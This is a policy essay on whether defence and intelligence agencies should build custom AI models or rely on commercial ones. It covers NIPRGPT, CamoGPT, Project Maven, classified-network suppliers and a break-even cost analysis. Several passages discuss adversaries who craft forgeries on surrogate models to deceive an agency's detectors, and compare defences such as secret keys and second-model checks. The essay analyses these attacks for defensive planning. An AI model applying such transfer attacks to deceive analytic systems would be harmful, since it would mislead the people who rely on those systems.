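The armed services had already tried building their own AI assistants. The Air Force Research Laboratory launched NIPRGPT in June 2024 to keep troops from putting sensitive data into unapproved chatbots. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Shutting Down AI Chatbot NIPRGPT* reports that some 700,000 people across the Pentagon used it before the Air Force scheduled its closure for 31 December 2025. Some AI companies had complained that the Air Force was wasting time and money on something they already sold.

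NIPRGPT was an adapted system because it used customised versions of public models. The Air Force never named those models, but the press reported that they included Gemini and Anthropic's Claude. If those reports were right, the Air Force failed to hide the models' identities, which would have helped an adversary choose a surrogate more than any other fact.

Owning the system caused other problems. The Army blocked NIPRGPT from its networks on 17 April 2025 over cybersecurity and data governance concerns, as Air & Space Forces Magazine reported at the time. When the Air Force announced the shutdown, it gave users no tool to move their work to GenAI.mil, and DefenseScoop reported that their chat histories would disappear.

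The Army has kept its own assistant, CamoGPT, but in a smaller role. According to DefenseScoop's *Army’s CamoGPT won’t be phased out* (2026), the tool uses Army doctrine and training materials to answer questions and has thousands of users a day. It appealed to users partly because the Army had no other service-wide platform. Once the Army opened a workspace with more than 23 commercial models, it returned CamoGPT to research, where it is now used to test AI agents. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, is working under a procurement strategy that Edwards's *Cameron Stanley* (2026) describes as "commercial-first".

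A commercial model can use private documents without being trained on them. In retrieval-augmented generation, software finds relevant passages in a private library and gives them to the model along with the user's question. The Department of the Air Force's *NIPRGPT Cybersecurity FAQ* (2025) lists this as part of NIPRGPT, and Fortune (2026) describes secure versions in which the commercial model serves only as a processing engine. Retrieval removes much of the need for a custom language model, because most of what an agency knows can stay in the library. It may also expose a forgery that contradicts the records. But retrieval doesn't change the model's weights, so a picture altered to fool the commercial model will probably still fool it when retrieval is added.

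### Classified networks and classified training

The supply of AI models for classified networks became a pressing concern in early 2026. Most military AI tools ran only on unclassified networks, and Anthropic was the only major AI company with products available on classified ones, according to *Pentagon Pushes AI Firms to Expand Tools to Classified Networks*, a Reuters report in Kyiv Post. Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded access for all lawful purposes, then designated the company a supply-chain risk.

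Officials had only recently understood how much they depended on Anthropic. *Top Pentagon official recalls the 'whoa moment'* (Ma, 2026) dates that realisation to before the break. By September the Pentagon had moved about 90 per cent of its classified work to other suppliers, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026). Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, told reporters that relying on one model, whoever made it, had been a mistake because any supplier can fall behind (Vincent, 2026).

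The replacements are mostly commercial as well. The Telegraph India's *Pentagon signs deals with top AI firms for classified networks* names seven companies that agreed to supply AI for classified networks. The stated aim is to help staff combine data and make decisions. Two of the companies, Nvidia and Reflection AI, work on open models. TechSpot's *The Pentagon just signed AI deals with OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, and Nvidia* explains that the Pentagon can inspect and modify such models for its own use. An agency that holds a copy of the weights can also keep running the model after a dispute with the developer. This is a strong reason to own a copy, but the adversary can download the same weights.

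In March 2026, MIT Technology Review reported that the Pentagon was planning to go further by letting AI companies train models on classified data in accredited data centres. According to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, a company would supply a copy of its model and the Pentagon would keep ownership of the data. Earlier contracts had covered only older computer-vision models and commercially available data. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* describes the resulting models as separate versions for military use.

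Even if the data is secret, these models would be adapted from existing ones and can inherit their weaknesses. The Pentagon planned to try unclassified material first, such as commercial satellite pictures, and see how well the models performed. At little extra cost, it could also test how well attacks prepared on the original model work on the retrained one.

Companies have begun to sell tools for such training in-house. Help Net Security's *Salesforce lets agencies train AI models within their own security boundaries* (2026) describes a product for training and fine-tuning models, including open-weight ones, on networks with no outside connection. Salesforce's stated reasons for using it are that the customer keeps its data and weights, and that general models don't understand specialised missions.

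### Models built because the data is missing elsewhere

The Israeli military has trained a language model on intercepted conversations that no company could have bought. In March 2025, +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians*, part of a joint investigation with the Guardian and Local Call, reported that Unit 8200, a military surveillance unit, was using millions of these conversations in Arabic. According to the Jerusalem Post, the unit wanted the model to understand spoken Arabic, particularly Palestinian and Lebanese dialects, and to answer questions about the people the unit monitors.

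Public models learn mainly from written text, and people rarely write as they speak on the telephone, so private data could make a language model more capable in this case. It might also make the model harder to imitate, though an adversary who speaks the dialect can record conversations too. The reports include no comparison with a commercial model and no test of deception.

The unit failed to keep the project secret. The Irish Examiner's *Israeli military creating ChatGPT-like tool using vast collection of Palestinian surveillance data* reports that a former military technologist who said he had overseen the project revealed part of it in a public talk. An adversary who heard the talk would have learned what kind of data to collect.

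Custom models have the longest record in imagery. The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 because it was collecting far more drone video than analysts could watch. The project's first models were built to detect 38 classes of object. Everyday photographs contain few vehicles seen from a drone at night, so the project had people label military footage. Maven has since grown to combine imagery models with commercial language models, including Claude until the dispute with Anthropic.

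Private footage did not guarantee an accurate model. Bloomberg reported in February 2024 that soldiers using Maven correctly identified objects such as tanks about 84 per cent of the time, while the system's algorithms were right about 60 per cent of the time, and less than 30 per cent in snow. An adversary facing such a model may be able to wait for bad weather instead of training a surrogate model.

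### Money, people and delay

The cost of a custom model depends mostly on what it has to do. A 2024 study for the research group Epoch AI, *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, estimated that training GPT-4 cost about $40 million in hardware and energy, and that the cost of the largest training runs was growing 2.4-fold a year. If that growth continued from GPT-4's release in March 2023, a leading model in September 2026 would cost about

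$40 million × 2.4³·⁵ ≈ $860 million,

before salaries. Efficient developers spend far less. The Chinese company DeepSeek put the final training run of its V3 model, released in December 2024, at about $5.6 million in rented computing, but that left out the earlier research and failed experiments. An agency starting without DeepSeek's engineers should expect to pay for many such experiments.

A detector for one kind of image needs relatively little computing, and paying people to label the examples often costs more. In 2024 the US National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses satellite pictures, announced a data-labelling programme worth up to $708 million. That money supports many models, but an agency can't avoid the expense of labelling for a secret model by using the public's labels. By comparison, the Pentagon's two-year contract for five ready-made detectors from Hive was worth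 $2.4 million.

Someone also has to check that a custom model keeps working. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, asked officials about ten Pentagon AI projects, including some that identify targets or process surveillance. Three of the ten officials did not know whether anyone would monitor their system continuously after it entered service. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) adds that the office that trains staff on the guidelines had filled only three of ten authorised posts. Other customers may notice when a commercial model starts to fail, but only the agency can notice a failure in a model nobody else has.

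Commercial models face delays too. *Pentagon adding ChatGPT to its enterprise generative AI platform* (Harper, 2026) reported the plan on 9 February 2026. *ChatGPT to debut on Pentagon's GenAI.mil in ‘early July’, OpenAI says* (Konkel and Kelley, 2026) reported in June that OpenAI expected an early July launch. ChatGPT went live for unclassified work on 31 August, 203 days after the announcement. On classified networks, the move away from Anthropic was still unfinished about six months after the Pentagon ordered it, although Maven's part of the move had been completed months earlier. An agency that hopes to stay ahead of adversaries by replacing its models every month would need a much faster process.

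The Pentagon is trying to find out what causes these delays. In October 2026 Michael ordered a study of the technical, security and purchasing obstacles to commercial AI on classified networks. The study could take 12 months from its start in November, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon Orders Review of Commercial AI, Cloud on Classified Networks*.

Starting from an open-weight model adds another lag. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. If an agency adapted one of them and then waited as long as GenAI.mil's users waited for ChatGPT, its analysts would be using a model nearly 11 months behind the best closed models. The two delays don't always add up this way, since a vendor can install its newest version on the day the government grants approval.

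Running a model on a government network can make it less useful. One US official told Vincent that 20 minutes with Claude at home produced as much work as four hours on government systems. The official blamed missing features, such as software agents and access to email, more than weak models. An adversary using the best commercial tools may be able to build surrogate models faster by a similar factor, though the official was describing ordinary work and gave only a personal estimate.

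### Specialist and general models

BloombergGPT was an early warning that a specialist language model can do worse than a general one in its own field. Bloomberg, the financial-data company, trained the 50-billion-parameter model in 2023, and about half of the training text came from financial sources, including its own archive. A comparison published that year, *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?*, found that GPT-4 did better on several of the same financial tasks, including judging sentiment and answering questions about company accounts. OpenAI had not built GPT-4 for finance, but it was a much more expensive model, and its general ability outweighed the benefit of Bloomberg's private archive on those tasks.

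In the 2024 study *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong and colleagues made a fairer comparison by testing specialised medical models against the general models they came from. They gave each language model three worked examples before every question. The medical version did better in 12.1 per cent of comparisons, worse in 38.2 per cent, and statistically tied in the rest. The general models' training data probably already included much of the medical text used for the extra training, which would explain why it added so little.

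Both results predate the current generation of models, but they suggest that before training its own language model, an agency should ask whether general models have already been trained on similar material. Diplomatic reports, foreign news and technical papers resemble text that is common in general models' training data, so extra training on them may achieve little that retrieval can't. An agency that insists on a separate model for this work will probably lose accuracy. Custom training may help more with telephone speech in a poorly documented dialect, because a general model may have been trained on almost none of it.

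Custom models are more often worth their cost for sensor data. Military radar, infrared video and signals from rare equipment may be missing from public collections, and the task can be as narrow as separating two types of vehicle. A small model trained on the right recordings could then outperform a far larger general one. It could also run on a drone or a satellite, where a large model wouldn't fit. For such a task, a custom model might both improve accuracy and make it harder for an adversary to rehearse, but the agency would have to test both effects.

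### What the NSA learned from secret ciphers

The US National Security Agency faced a similar choice between secret designs and commercial products. In 1993, the White House announced the Clipper chip, which encrypted telephone calls with Skipjack, one of the agency's secret ciphers. The government would hold a copy of each chip's key so that police could listen to calls when legally authorized.

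Critics did not trust a cipher they couldn't examine, so the government let five outside experts study it. The experts found no significant risk of a shortcut that would break it, and concluded that its strength did not depend on keeping the design secret. The government kept it secret to stop people from making compatible devices without the government's spare key. A design can therefore be classified for a good reason unrelated to resisting attack, as is true of most government models.

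The NSA declassified Skipjack in June 1998. Within a year, Eli Biham, Alex Biryukov and Adi Shamir had published an attack on a version with 31 of its 32 rounds, the repeated steps that scramble the message. Their attack was only slightly faster than trying every key, and it did not break the full cipher. The experts' conclusion held up, but outsiders had quickly shown that the design had little security margin.

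Since then the NSA has relied more on public designs. In 2003 the US government approved AES, a public cipher, for classified information, although the NSA continued to use secret ciphers for some purposes. The NSA's later programme, Commercial Solutions for Classified, protects secret data with two layers of commercial encryption. The products must be sufficiently independent, for example by coming from different manufacturers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the data. Agencies get current technology without waiting years for custom equipment.

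The equivalent for an analytic model would be to check a commercial detector against a second one that makes different mistakes. GenAI.mil already offers staff three chatbots, and *ChatGPT, Grok Added to War Department's AI System Options*, an article by Lopez for the Pentagon's news service, mentions the chance to get "a first, second and third opinion." But letting users consult whichever chatbot they like doesn't provide a systematic check, and separately built models often make the same mistakes.

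Adding a second encryption layer helps much more than adding a second detector. If each layer has its own key, an eavesdropper must normally defeat both layers to read the message, whereas a single forgery may fool both detectors.

A custom model may make errors on ordinary material every day, whereas a good cipher lets the recipient recover exactly the message that the sender wrote.

The NSA was also ahead of academic cryptographers. In the 1970s it knew about differential cryptanalysis, a powerful way of attacking ciphers that academics did not publish until around 1990, so outsiders had reason to believe that its secret designs might be better than public ones. The Pentagon's reliance on commercial suppliers suggests that others now lead in language models. The NSA's deputy director said in August 2026 that the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, according to *NSA wants access to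 ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Agencies may still have a comparable lead in interpreting radar data from their own satellites.

### A break-even rule

An agency can combine these costs in one inequality. Suppose it screens N items a year and an adversary makes D attempts at deception. A shared commercial model has an ordinary error rate of e₁ and misses a share p₁ of the deceptions. For a custom model the figures are e₂ and p₂. Let H be the average harm from a successful deception, h the average harm from an ordinary error, and K the extra yearly cost of the custom model. The custom model repays its cost if

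D(p₁ − p₂)H > N(e₂ − e₁)h + K.

A custom government model is worth building when the harm from the deceptions it prevents exceeds the harm from the ordinary errors it adds plus the money spent on it.

Take N = 1,000,000 and D = 200, and suppose the custom model is one percentage point less accurate. Suppose also that deception succeeds 90 per cent of the time against the shared model and 35 per cent against the custom one, the rates that attackers achieved in the Gmail tests with the weights and with a single surrogate. All these inputs are illustrative, since no agency has published its own. The custom model prevents

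200 × (0.90 − 0.35) = 110

deceptions and adds 10,000 ordinary errors. Leaving out money, it is worthwhile only if a deception does at least 10,000/110 ≈ 91 times as much harm as an ordinary error.

That threshold may be easy to meet. An ordinary error often wastes a few minutes of an analyst's time, while a forged order that starts a military alert could do thousands of times more harm. But the adversary may train more surrogates and raise its success rate back to 80 per cent. The model would then prevent only 20 deceptions, and each would have to do 500 times the harm of an ordinary error for the model to break even.

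An average also obscures the worst ordinary errors. If one in a hundred of the added mistakes causes the model to miss something as important as what the deceivers are hiding, the custom model causes 100 serious failures and prevents 110. Once the adversary has recovered, the model prevents only 20 while still causing 100, so it does more harm than good even if it costs nothing.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. Each row below changes one thing in the first example:

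| Change | Deceptions prevented | Ordinary errors added | Harm ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 110 | 10,000 | 91 |
| Adversary recovers to 80 per cent | 20 | 10,000 | 500 |
| Crude edits work 60 per cent of the time on either model | 60 | 10,000 | 167 |
| 2,000 attempts a year | 1,100 | 10,000 | 9 |
| 10 attempts a year | 5.5 | 10,000 | 1,818 |
| Accuracy loss of a tenth of a point | 110 | 1,000 | 9 |
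| A million items a day | 110 | 3,650,000 | 33,182 |

The last row shows why it makes little sense to accept lower accuracy in a fast model that sorts everything an agency collects. A model that checks a few thousand important files has far fewer chances to make ordinary mistakes and may encounter a larger share of the deceptions. An agency could use the commercial model for most of its material and the custom one for those files.

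D is the hardest number to estimate because the agency doesn't see the deceptions that succeed. It can estimate p₁ and p₂ by hiring people to attack both models, but those attacks won't measure how often a foreign service will try. If officials can't agree whether D is nearer 10 or 2,000, the table gives them little reason to spend money on protection alone.

### Adding money and the adversary's other targets

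Suppose the custom model costs an extra $5 million a year and an ordinary error does $100 of harm, about the price of an hour of an analyst's time. The errors add $1 million, for a total of $6 million, or about $55,000 for each of 110 prevented deceptions. If the adversary recovers and the model prevents only 20, the cost rises to $300,000 each. Either price could be reasonable for a warning system but far too high for sorting news articles. A leading language model at several hundred million dollars would cost millions per deception prevented.

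A custom model is easier to justify if it is more accurate than a commercial one, as it might be for radar. If its accuracy is one percentage point higher, it avoids 10,000 ordinary errors at $100 each and saves $1 million. The net cost falls to $4 million, or about $36,000 for each of the 110 deceptions. If an ordinary error does $500 of harm, the savings cover the full $5 million, and the agency should buy the model even if nobody tries to deceive it. A custom model that needs many deceptions to justify its cost is usually no better at its ordinary job than a commercial product.

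An adversary can spread the cost of attacking a shared model across many targets. Suppose a reliable attack on a commercial model costs $1 million to prepare and 20 organisations worth deceiving use that model. The adversary pays $50,000 per target. If the agency, one of the 20, switches to a custom model that is just as easy to fool, the adversary must spend another $1 million to attack it alone. A criminal group expecting to gain $400,000 from each target would no longer find the agency worth attacking. The agency would then avoid all 180 successful deceptions in the example, at a cost of about $33,000 each.

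A custom model deters opportunists more reliably than it deters foreign intelligence services, the adversaries that an intelligence agency worries about most. These services may want to deceive one particular agency, and a surrogate model costs little compared with a real operation. Sharing a model also helps defenders, because 20 customers have more chances than one to discover an attack, and the vendor can spread the cost of repairs among them.

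### Cheaper ways to get some of the protection

An agency can compare the custom model with an adapted one that has an extra safeguard, such as a secret key. The adapted model alone may be nearly as easy to fool as its commercial base, so suppose deception succeeds 90 per cent of the time. Suppose adding a key cuts this to 60 per cent, costs $500,000 a year and lowers accuracy by 0.3 points. Keys did better than that in Gmail and about as well in a test of nine keyed models on small photographs.

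The alternative is to check each item with a second, dissimilar model, also for $500,000. Suppose that, as in Leong's tests of prompt classifiers, the check stops 83.7 per cent of otherwise successful deceptions if the adversary has not prepared for it and 30 per cent if it has. At the false-alarm rate in those tests, analysts would spend about $58,000 worth of time a year on false alarms.

| Option | Yearly cost, including errors and false alarms | Deceptions prevented | Cost of each |
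|---|---|---|---|
| Custom model, one surrogate | $6.0 million | 110 | $55,000 |
| Custom model, adversary recovers | $6.0 million | 20 | $300,000 |
| Adapted model with secret key | $0.8 million | 60 | $13,000 |
| Adapted model with second model, adversary prepared | $0.56 million | 54 | $10,300 |
| Adapted model with second model, adversary unprepared | $0.56 million | 151 | $3,700 |

The prices for the key and the second model are guesses, and results from text prompts may not apply to satellite pictures. The table also assumes that analysts recognise a deception once an alarm flags it, which is doubtful for a very good forgery. Still, the second model would have to cost more than five times the assumed price to match the custom model's $55,000 per deception, even though the comparison favours the custom model by testing it against the weak adversary and the check against the prepared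 one.

Cheap safeguards also reduce what a custom model can add. With a second model as the safeguard, a prepared adversary still succeeds in 126 of the 200 attempts. Replacing that safeguard with the custom model would reduce the number to 70, preventing another 56 deceptions for an extra $5.4 million, or about $97,000 each. An agency that compares the custom model only with an unprotected commercial one would calculate a cost of $55,000 per deception prevented, and might approve a purchase it would reject at $97,000.
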